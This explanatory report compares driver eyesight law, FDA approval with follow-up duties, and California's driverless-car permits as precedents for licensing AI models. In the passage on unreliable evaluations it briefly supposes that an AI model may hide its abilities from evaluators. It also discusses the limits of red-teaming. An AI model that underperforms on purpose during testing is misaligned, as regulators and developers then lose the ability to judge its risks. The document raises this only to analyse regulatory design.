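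In *Albertsons v. Kirkingburg* (1999), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Albertsons on this point. The company's eyesight rule was a binding federal regulation. The Federal Highway Administration had set the standard after reviewing accident experience and consulting its medical advisers, which the Court called a considered determination. But the waivers were an experiment to collect data, and the agency had admitted that it did not yet have evidence that a lower standard would be safe. If Albertsons had lost, it would have had to justify the government's own safety rule again for each driver with a waiver.

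But FHWA had no good evidence for the existing standard either. A study it had commissioned found a lack of data linking eyesight problems to truck safety. The Court gave the older rule the benefit of the doubt because an agency had thought about it and adopted it properly, but a rule can pass that procedural test and still be wrong. Twenty years later, the University of Alabama's study found no higher collision rate among drivers with a weak second eye.

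The same opinion contains a good argument for judging people individually. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat one-eyed vision as a disability in every case because people with it differ in how much the weaker eye sees, how old they were when they lost their sight, and how well they have adapted. These differences presumably also affect how safely people drive. The Court applied this reasoning only to the definition of disability and left the safety question to the regulators.

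The ruling made waivers less valuable to drivers, since an employer could ignore them. It also gave agencies less reason to avoid granting experimental waivers, since doing so would not weaken the underlying rule.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Glatzel* (2014), upholding a fixed eyesight standard that had no exceptions for lorry drivers. EU law required them to have a visual acuity of at least 0.1 (20/200) in the weaker eye. Wolfgang Glatzel, a German driver, fell below this in one eye but saw well with both eyes open, and the Bavarian authorities refused him a lorry licence. The court held that lawmakers have broad discretion when they must weigh road safety against the interests of disabled people on disputed medical evidence, and that they may choose a fixed minimum. The European Commission had already lowered that minimum from 0.5 to 0.1 in 2009 on expert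 advice. US regulators reached the opposite conclusion about the same condition, and an American with Glatzel's eyesight might now qualify to drive a truck after an annual visit to an eye specialist.

### What an individual test costs

Canadian courts have been the least willing to accept blanket rules. Terry Grismer, from British Columbia, had homonymous hemianopia, which removes the same half of the view from both eyes. The province required a field of vision of 120 degrees, measured with the head and eyes still. It had occasionally relaxed this requirement for other drivers but never for anyone with Grismer's condition. The Council of Canadians with Disabilities' *Grismer Case Factum*, a written argument supporting him, describes how he learned to compensate with prism glasses. The province never tested whether he could drive safely with them. He would have qualified for a licence in Great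 Britain, Japan and at least 30 US states.

In a Swedish study that let people with the condition move their eyes and head, only a minority could compensate for their loss of vision. The parties disagreed over whether the province had to look for that minority. The province's own medical expert said that an examiner could assess Grismer individually with a very long road test or a sophisticated driving simulator, though he thought the road test impractical. A human rights tribunal decided that the expense of road tests and the shortage of simulators did not excuse the province from considering them. British Columbia's Court of Appeal reversed that decision, saying there was "not a shred of evidence" that testing was feasible.

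In December 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada restored the tribunal's decision. The province had to prove that its standard made every possible accommodation short of "undue hardship". The law firm Emond Harnden, in *The duty to accommodate after Meiorin and Grismer*, quotes the three kinds of hardship the court would accept: "impossibility, serious risk or excessive cost". The province could therefore have kept its ban by proving that nobody with the condition could drive safely, or that testing them would be impossible or far too expensive. An expert's opinion that a test was impractical did not prove either. Grismer had died by then, and the court did not decide whether he could have driven safely.

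The 120-degree figure remained in use as a way to decide who needed an individual assessment. The tribunal had found that use reasonable and objected only to treating the figure as a final answer. The standard thus became a rebuttable presumption, a rule that applies unless the person concerned proves that their case is different. RoadSafetyBC's *Driver Medical Fitness Manual Introduction and Principles*, the province's guide for its licensing staff, now states that the decision requires them to judge drivers on their individual abilities, not on the presumed characteristics of a group.

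Another British Columbia driver, William Bolster, had 20/70 vision from birth and had driven heavy trucks for 13 years with the province's permission. In 1998 a doctor reported his eyesight to the authorities, but added that he did not think Bolster was dangerous and that a road test might be fair. Officials cancelled his licence without notice on the advice of a retired doctor who was not an eye specialist, according to the Supreme Court of British Columbia in *HMTQ v. Bolster* (2005). Three eye specialists then reviewed his file and all opposed giving him a truck licence. One wrote that whatever Bolster's driving history, "I cannot bring myself to believe" that he could drive safely.

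In 2003 the province agreed to an individual assessment if Bolster paid the estimated C$1,145 himself, which he could not afford. A few weeks before a tribunal was due to hear his complaint, the province offered to pay. He took the assessment, and in February 2004 the province gave him back the same licence it had cancelled more than five years before. The tribunal awarded him about C$142,000 in lost wages and also held that refusing to pay for the assessment was itself discrimination. The province asked a court to overturn the decision.

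Bolster's assessment did not prove that the specialists were wrong about his risk. A road test can show whether a driver notices hazards and reacts in time, but crashes are too rare for it to measure how often he will have one. Even a long crash-free record is weaker evidence than it seems. At the rate for ordinary truck drivers in FMCSA's 2016 study, about 0.028 crashes a year, a driver has a 69% chance of having no crashes in 13 years. A driver with twice that crash rate still has a 48% chance. Assessing drivers individually is fairer than judging them by diagnosis, but it can still approve an unsafe driver.

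Canadian judges have nevertheless continued to require individual assessments. In 2020 an Ontario judge found the province's eyesight rules for bus drivers unconstitutional in the case of a woman who had lost an eye to cancer (The Canadian Press, *Bus driver with one eye wins discrimination case*, 2020). The judge objected, among other things, that the rules allowed no individual exemption based on how well a one-eyed person could drive. She suspended her ruling for 12 months.

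### When a blanket rule is lawful

A higher average risk in the excluded group is rarely enough on its own to justify a blanket rule. Judges are more willing to accept one if an accident would be very severe. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, an accident that would do a thousand times as much harm as another could justify the same precaution at a thousandth of the probability. But the Canadian authorities lost both their cases even though road accidents can kill people. Even when severity justifies acting on a smaller risk, the authority must still show that the people it excludes pose that risk.

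A blanket rule is also easier to defend if nobody can reliably predict which members of the group are dangerous, or if finding out would cost too much. The courts disagree about how much proof this needs. Canada's Supreme Court required the province to provide evidence of the hardship. In *Morton*, UPS also had to show that the drivers could not be told apart. The European court let lawmakers choose a fixed standard while the medical evidence was still in dispute. Requiring proof gives the authority a reason to investigate; otherwise it can keep its rule for decades without doing so.

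The third consideration is who made the rule and for what purpose. Albertsons won with a federal regulation that applied to the job Kirkingburg wanted, while UPS had applied a heavy-truck standard to vans. The 120-degree standard in Grismer came from a guide for physicians, and the province had never made it a regulation. Even regulations can fail, as Ontario's eyesight standards did under the Canadian constitution. In the US and the EU, though, a regulator that has consulted experts and recorded its reasons has a good chance of keeping a fixed standard, even if the supporting data are limited.

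### Whether this reasoning applies to AI

Disability law protects people from being harmed by assumptions about a group they belong to. An AI model has no claim to that protection, and neither does the company that built it. If a regulator wrongly refuses a model, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a useful product. Those losses matter, but they are not the injustice that Arline complained of. Lawmakers can therefore reasonably accept more mistaken refusals of AI models than a court would accept of disabled drivers. They can also require the developer to prove that its model is safe, which is practical because the developer holds most of the evidence.

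The courts' reasoning about evidence is easier to transfer, because it concerns how to judge a risk and not who has rights. A regulator could ask the four *Arline* questions about a model that is unusually good at hacking: how the model could lead to harm, how long the danger would last, how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The question about duration is useful because a model that finds security holes may become less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix them. A developer that publishes the weights cannot restrict access in the meantime.

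Safeguards would take the place of accommodation, so before refusing a model outright, the regulator would ask whether filters or access limited to vetted customers could reduce the risk enough. Judging present ability, as the ADA requires, also matters more for AI than for people, because developers keep changing their models.

UPS's mistake would be easy to repeat in AI law. Suppose lawmakers choose a compute threshold to decide which developers must file safety reports, and a later government uses the same number to decide which models to ban. A rough proxy may be good enough for a reporting requirement, but the government would need much better evidence to justify the ban.

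Cost is a weak argument for a blanket ban on the most advanced models. British Columbia could not show that individual tests were too expensive for drivers, even though drivers are numerous and mostly not rich. For the companies that build the most advanced models, even an elaborate evaluation costs little compared with training. People who know how to do the evaluation are scarcer than money. The cost argument is much stronger for the many small models that other developers release, and it favours a general rule that leaves most of them unrestricted.

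The case for a blanket rule is stronger if evaluations are unreliable. A driving examiner watches somebody do the task that matters, whereas an AI evaluator may be looking at a model that is hiding its abilities, or testing for a disaster that has never happened. If nobody can tell the dangerous models in a class from the safe ones, the logic of *Morton* would allow a rule that blocks some safe ones. But this gives the regulator a reason not to pay for good evaluations, since without them it can always say that prediction is impossible. One remedy is to make the rule temporary and require the regulator to look for better tests while it is in force.

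The possible size of the harm also favours caution under the reasoning in *Exxon*. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps somebody cause a mass-casualty attack could justify a restriction that would be absurd for a truck driver. But this reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify any ban by imagining a large enough disaster. The Fifth Circuit expected evidence that the risks were real and not based on stereotypes. Regulators have no equivalent of crash records for catastrophic AI misuse, so they would need other evidence, such as experiments on whether a model helps people complete the difficult steps of an attack that they could not manage with existing tools.

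The tribunal's solution for Grismer may be the most useful precedent for AI. A compute threshold that leads to an individual assessment can be useful even if it is a fairly poor proxy for danger, because a harmless model above the threshold can still be sold after it is tested. But dangerous models below the threshold would go untested, just as a 120-degree vision standard would never have led to a road test for a reckless driver with perfect eyesight.

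## Medicines and medical devices approved with follow-up duties

Many proposals for AI licensing copy the system run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Like British Columbia after the Grismer ruling, the FDA uses a general rule to decide which cases need an individual assessment. It sorts medical devices into three classes by intended use and risk. Companies can sell most Class I products, such as bandages, without asking the agency first. They must show that most Class II products, such as powered wheelchairs, are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a procedure called 510(k) clearance. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, are in Class III and need premarket approval based on evidence about the particular device.

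A device's risk class largely determines how much is known about it before patients use it. Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues note in *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (2020) that the FDA typically requires no clinical evidence for low- and moderate-risk devices. A high-risk device usually needs a feasibility study and one main trial.

### An AI eye test

In April 2018 the FDA allowed IDx to sell IDx-DR, the first AI system that could give a screening result without a doctor also reading the images. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. No similar product was on sale for comparison, so IDx used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

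IDx submitted a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had the disease, the software would miss about 26 of them and send about 80 other people to a specialist unnecessarily. These errors look more acceptable because about half of Americans with diabetes were not seeing an eye doctor every year, so many of the 26 would otherwise have had no test.

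FDA required IDx to market the software only for adults without an existing diagnosis of retinopathy, to train the staff who take the photographs, and to define which technical changes could significantly affect safety. It also made such conditions the requirements for a new Class II category, so that later companies with similar software could apply through 510(k). FDA thus created a general rule after one decision, whereas trucking regulators needed 30 years and individual decisions on thousands of drivers to create one for eyesight. Each new product must still have its own clinical results.

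### Approving updates in advance

A company can keep retraining an AI device on new images after selling it, whereas a pacemaker's hardware stays the same. If every significant change needed a new application, patients would wait months for improvements, and some companies would not bother to make them. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) describes FDA's solution, which lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. FDA then authorises a defined set of later changes along with the device.

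The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the changes the company intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that companies can use these plans with all three kinds of application, but that some changes still require a new submission.

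For example, the maker of an eye test might want to retrain its software to work with a second camera. The plan would name the camera, set aside test images and require the new version to detect at least as much disease as the old one. If the new version passed, the company could send it straight to clinics. If the company wanted the software to detect glaucoma as well, it would have to apply again.

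Developers of general-purpose AI models would find such a plan harder to write, because they often cannot predict what further training will enable a model to do. A regulator could instead set limits on the updated model. For example, it could allow any update that keeps the model's score on a hacking test below a stated level and leaves its safeguards working. The individual approval would then include a capability threshold.

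Small changes can also add up. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes research in which makers of skin devices increasingly won approval for minor changes without clinical data. The review also reports that applications to change approved devices were associated with a 30% higher risk of recall. The changes may not be the cause, since devices that change often may be more complicated. But FDA had reviewed those changes individually, and under a change control plan it would not review each one before release.

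### Drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, is a large test of whether companies carry out follow-up duties. It allows drugs for serious conditions onto the market based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. According to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), the programme has brought drugs to patients about three years earlier.

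About half of the confirmatory trials that FDA requires after accelerated approval are late. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined 177 such trials for approvals between 2012 and July 2021. FDA typically allowed three and a half years. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were finished or due, and 54 of those had missed their deadlines. Companies completed 27 of the late trials a median of one year after the deadline and withdrew the drug's approved use in three cases. The other 24 trials were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

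A finished trial does not always settle whether the drug works. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) reports a study of 46 uses of cancer drugs that FDA approved early between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, yet FDA had given full approval to 63%, so at least nine of the 46 received it without a demonstrated benefit. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and trials of the remaining 15% were still running. FDA often accepted a second proxy as confirmation of the first, most commonly how long patients lived before their cancer got worse. In one case it gave full approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

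*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gives more recent figures. By August 2025 the FDA had granted 230 accelerated approvals for cancer, of which 31 (13%) had ended in withdrawal. This share is lower than in the older group partly because many recent drugs have not yet finished their trials. Of 161 approvals based on trials with no comparison group, 71 had become full approvals and 67 were still awaiting confirmation, 18 of them past their deadline. The other 23 had been withdrawn after an average of five years, usually because the confirmatory trial found no benefit.

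The original proxy carried some information. Tumours shrank in a median of 38% of patients for drugs that later gained full approval, compared with 24% for drugs later withdrawn. Delay is also informative. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 cancer approvals that FDA eventually made permanent, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest. An AI regulator could likewise treat an overdue safety report as a bad sign, since a company with good results has good reason to submit them.

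FDA has rarely had to force a drug off the market. RAPS's *Accelerated approval in oncology* summarises an early review of cancer approvals that counted five withdrawals, four of them voluntary. The exception was Avastin, which lost its approval for one type of breast cancer in 2011 by decision of FDA's commissioner. Doctors may respond to bad results without an order. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that use of several cancer drugs fell after a failed trial, even though the drugs stayed on sale for other cancers. AI models have no equivalent of a prescribing doctor who reads the results and stops using the product.

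The programme has nevertheless extended many lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of early access, compared with waiting for full approval, for patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. About 179,000 patients received drugs early between 2012 and 2020 and gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. Of the patients, 17% took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. The estimate applies survival results from trials to Medicare patients, who may be older and frailer than trial participants.

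The FDA could not have known which three approvals would matter most, and that is a good argument for approving promising products early. The argument is weaker for AI, because a cancer patient who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk in the hope of living longer, while a model that helps criminals break into hospitals harms people who never agreed to its release.

Congress tightened the accelerated approval programme in December 2022. As Deshmukh and colleagues explain, FDA gained more authority to ensure that confirmatory trials are under way before approval. Companies must also report progress every six months, and the law sets out clearer steps for withdrawing drugs that fail. But accelerated approval still has no expiry date. A drug stays on sale until the company gives up the approval or FDA takes it away, so the company benefits from delay. A truck driver's medical exemption, by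 contrast, lapsed after two years, so a driver who delayed renewing it lost his permission to drive.

### Other required studies

FDA also orders studies of drugs that it has approved in the normal way, for instance to investigate a serious side effect. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, reports that 70% of the 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024 were on schedule. This figure overstates progress because FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts a study as on schedule even if it has not begun, provided that its planned start date has not passed. Of the 316 studies that FDA required in the 2018 financial year, companies had fulfilled only 35% six years later, and another 24% were delayed. Companies must also send FDA a yearly update on their unfinished studies, but 13% of the 750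 updates due in 2024 did not arrive that year.

Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, describes more encouraging research, in which companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials of drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. The sample is small compared with the about 300 new requirements the FDA issues every year.

Companies have a fairly good record of finishing required device studies, but they take a long time. Rathi and colleagues followed 28 high-risk devices that FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. Eight to ten years later, companies had completed 25 of the 33 studies that FDA had required. The researchers also looked at 22 published trials, required or voluntary, that set out to show that a device was better than an alternative. In 12 of them, the device was no better, and in two of those 12 it was worse.

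Early evidence is also a poor guide to which devices will be recalled. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on 193 high-risk devices that FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had undergone a serious recall, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months, and few features of a device or its trials predicted a recall. Devices with a required follow-up study were more likely to be recalled than the others (40% against 23%), which may mean that FDA had correctly identified the riskier ones.

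FDA relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems with medical devices. They submit more than 95% of the reports in its main database of device injuries and malfunctions, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, and usually have 30 days to do so. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) describes a study in which nearly a third of manufacturers' reports could not be confirmed as on time. Three companies submitted about half of the late reports. An AI regulator that depends on developers' own incident reports should expect similar gaps and would need some way to check the reports, such as random inspections of usage records.

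### What reviews cost

FDA charges companies for reviewing their devices. The fees in the table are for the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, and come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The review goals come from an unofficial guide, rapath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*, and the number of applications comes from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

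| Application | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Review goal | Applications in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days | 4,151 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days | 69 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days | 581, including changes to approved devices |

Companies can wait longer than these goals specify, because FDA doesn't count the days it spends waiting for them to answer its questions. The agency had met or was on track to meet 46 of its 48 performance goals for 2023 to 2025. Drug reviews take a similar time. Du and colleagues found a median review time of 208 days for 38 cancer drugs with accelerated approval.

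The fees have just risen by 10%, and FDA expects them to bring in about $418 million in base revenue this year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. FDA receives more than 21,000 device submissions a year, so this averages about $20,000 per submission. Its authority to collect the fees expires in September 2027, and FDA (2026) has begun consulting on a renewal until 2032. An AI regulator funded this way could afford expert staff, but it would depend on the companies it regulates and on Congress renewing the fees every five years.

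Fees are a small part of the cost of approval. Companies spend far more on the experiments they must do before the agency decides (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). A leading AI developer would probably mind weeks of delay more than the fee.

### Whether the model suits AI

Carpenter (a political scientist who wrote a history of FDA) and Ezell argue that approval regulation is strong because it combines compulsory testing with a veto. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon need approval for its next product. Both incentives would apply to AI companies, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI meets the conditions that make FDA's system work.

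One problem is defining the product. The FDA approves a particular molecule, so it can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took the same drug. AI developers and their customers can alter a model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear how much must change before it counts as a new model. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The business that deploys a model may also add its own safeguards without knowing much about how the developer built it. Change control plans could cover the developer's updates but would do little about changes that thousands of customers make.

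A second difficulty is that nobody knows the full range of AI risks. FDA reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. AI evaluators have no comparable list of possible disasters and cannot assign reliable probabilities to the ones they can think of. They often use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly, but this mostly finds problems that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

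The third problem is copying. A drug that fails its trials goes unused and endangers few people. But thieves can take an unreleased AI model's weights, or a rival can build something similar, so a regulator might have to require approval before training begins. The FDA also gets help from doctors and insurers, who generally avoid unapproved treatments, while AI has few such gatekeepers. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. However, training an advanced model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect it, and the expense may keep the number of companies small enough to supervise.

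Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, although they could develop. The FDA's powers grew slowly. A 1906 law let the government remove bad medicines only after they were on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and, in 1962, required companies to prove that their drugs worked. By analogy, governments could start with registration and incident reporting for AI, then use what they learn to design an approval system.

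Supporters of an FDA for AI think this could take too long. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed such an agency to Congress in 2023 and said it should weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Stein and Dunlop made a detailed case for one the same year, and Carpenter and Ezell cite them for the view that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start. Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. Society could recover from those deaths and write a better law, which might not be possible after the worst AI accidents.

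Supporters can also reply that good tests will not appear until a regulator demands them, and drug companies do run large trials mainly because FDA will not approve their products otherwise. But a veto gives companies a reason to test without identifying which dangers to test for. Carpenter and Ezell note that FDA's standards developed alongside advances in statistics and cancer research, much of which happened outside the agency. The case for approval is therefore strongest for dangers that evaluators can already measure reasonably well, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems, and much weaker for those nobody has thought of yet.

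## Driverless cars licensed company by company

Driverless cars are a good test of case-by-case approval for AI because regulators already know how to count crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the cars company by company. It decides whether each company may test its cars on public roads, and later whether the company may put them into service. It also limits where, when and how fast the cars drive, and can tighten those limits or withdraw its permission.

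### Three permits

The current rules date from 28 April 2026. They set out three stages, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises:

| Permit | Main requirements for an ordinary car | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trials off public roads, $5 million of cover for damages, a safety case | Two years |
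| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, a constant link to remote staff, a plan for police and firefighters | Two years |
| Deployment | 50,000 miles at the previous stage, an assessment of the test data, an updated safety case | No expiry date |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. This test is looser than the one for truck drivers' exemptions because it doesn't require the car to be as safe as any particular driver. An application costs $3,275, about half a percent of what the FDA charges to review a high-risk medical device.

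The required mileage proves very little about safety. In the cities where Waymo, the largest US operator, first ran its service, human drivers have about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. A driver with that rate has an 87% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a system with three times the crash rate would still have a 66% chance. The test miles are more useful for finding faults, and companies must also report hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic.

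Each permit covers an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the company says its cars can drive. An early deployment permit from the California DMV let Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, drive only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, could drive at up to 65 mph. According to a May 2025 list, the DMV allowed WeRide, a smaller company, to drive only in daytime, at up to 50 mph and in nothing worse than light rain.

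A company needs new approval to add an area, type of road or vehicle model, to extend its hours, to drop a weather restriction, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. It must first drive another 25,000 test miles. But it can replace the driving software, which makes every decision on the road, without a new application, as long as the car stays within its approved conditions. The FDA's change control plans are stricter, since they require a medical device maker to agree in advance how it will test each update.

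After approval, companies report their mileage and stranded cars every quarter and send the DMV their crash reports. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, and the company must send that notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If something goes wrong, the department can shrink the fleet, close certain roads to it or require a safety driver without suspending the permit.

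### A second permit to carry passengers

A company that wants to charge fares also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates hired cars. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV judges whether the cars can drive safely and the commission looks at risks to passengers. The company must write a passenger safety plan covering, for example, how riders identify the right car, how they reach a human during a trip, and what happens if somebody threatens them.

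Waymo applied for its first such permit in December 2022 and received it eight months later. A California appeal court later upheld the commission's decision, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. The commission took six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles and eight weeks to approve San José. It took more than six months to approve the latest expansion, which covers more of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, on 14 August 2026.

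San Diego's public transport agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say. The commission's staff rejected the protest because road safety was the DMV's job and the commission had already settled the policy questions. Splitting the decision lets each agency concentrate on what it knows, but objectors can easily take their case to the wrong one.

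If the DMV suspends a company's permit, the company's permission to carry passengers lapses automatically. The rules for regaining that permission are muddled. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, would let staff restore it once the DMV has reinstated the permit and the company has shown that it has fixed the problem.

### What the federal government controls

US law does not require a federal licence for driving software. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. A company needs an exemption from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, only if its vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. For example, the taxis made by Zoox, which Amazon owns, have no steering wheel, windscreen wipers or rear-view mirrors.

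Under the law in 2025, NHTSA could usually exempt up to 2,500 of each manufacturer's vehicles a year, for two years at a time, if the company showed that they were about as safe as vehicles that met the standards. NHTSA granted the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020, to the delivery company Nuro, and required it to report on how the vehicles performed. The House of Representatives voted in 2017 to raise the cap in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill. A separate exemption covers research and demonstrations, and Zoox received one in August 2025.

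The cap adds a categorical threshold to an individual approval, which limits the harm if NHTSA has misjudged a vehicle. But whether the cap applies depends on the vehicle's equipment, which is a poor proxy for how well the software drives. Waymo has put thousands of driverless cars on the road outside the cap because they still have steering wheels.

NHTSA's main source of information about driverless cars is an order that has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Under the June 2025 version, companies must report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill somebody or send them to hospital, within five days, and lesser ones monthly. California requires copies of these reports and has written the June 2025 requirements into its own rules, so the requirements will still apply there if NHTSA cancels the order.

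### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise representatives met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information.

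The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had meant to play the video for officials without describing it, and that a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. It paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and later agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

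The fines were trivial for a company of Cruise's size, and losing the permits did far more damage. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might have settled for a smaller fleet or a software fix. A regulator that can stop a company's whole business gives it a strong reason to be honest, but only if the company expects to be caught. Cruise was caught because a second agency knew what had happened. The crash also happened on a city street, and the injured woman, witnesses and emergency crews could describe it.

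The DMV's 2026 rules let it demand video and software details after any incident, and it can suspend a company immediately for misrepresenting safety information. The rules also require each car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum would not have helped with Cruise, because the part the DMV missed happened after the impact.

Cruise's crash figures had been poor before October. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco using data that companies had filed with regulators. Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 crashes per million miles in its pilot and 63.9 in its commercial service, compared with 14.1 for Waymo. Cruise's rates were well above the human benchmark, and Waymo's was below it. Most crashes of this kind are minor, and the Cruise figures cover only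 about 750,000 miles and roughly 45 crashes, but the gap is too large to be chance. The CPUC had authorised both companies to expand on 10 August 2023. Eight days later, after further collisions, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven much further without a person at the wheel than any other US company. Its cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The detailed peer-reviewed comparisons cover fewer miles. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

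| Study | Miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |
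| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87% to 99%) |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% (76% to 98%) |

The 2025 study, which uses data through January of that year, sorted crashes into eleven types. Compared with human drivers, the reduction was largest for intersection crashes, and injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less common. No type was significantly more common.

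Waymo employees wrote both of the Kusano papers, and the insurance study was a joint project with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo has an obvious interest in the results but could not easily have invented them, because the crashes come from reports it must file with NHTSA, which anyone can download. Outsiders have to rely more on Waymo's word for its mileage, although California now collects that figure too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types, using reports from every company. It therefore cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results fit the large reductions at intersections.

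The choice of human benchmark is harder to settle. People don't report many minor crashes to the police, so the researchers adjusted the human rate upwards. In the 7.1 million-mile study, the adjusted human rate was about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.6 for Waymo. If the adjustment were too large and the true human rate were a third lower, Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds lower. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether it has one.

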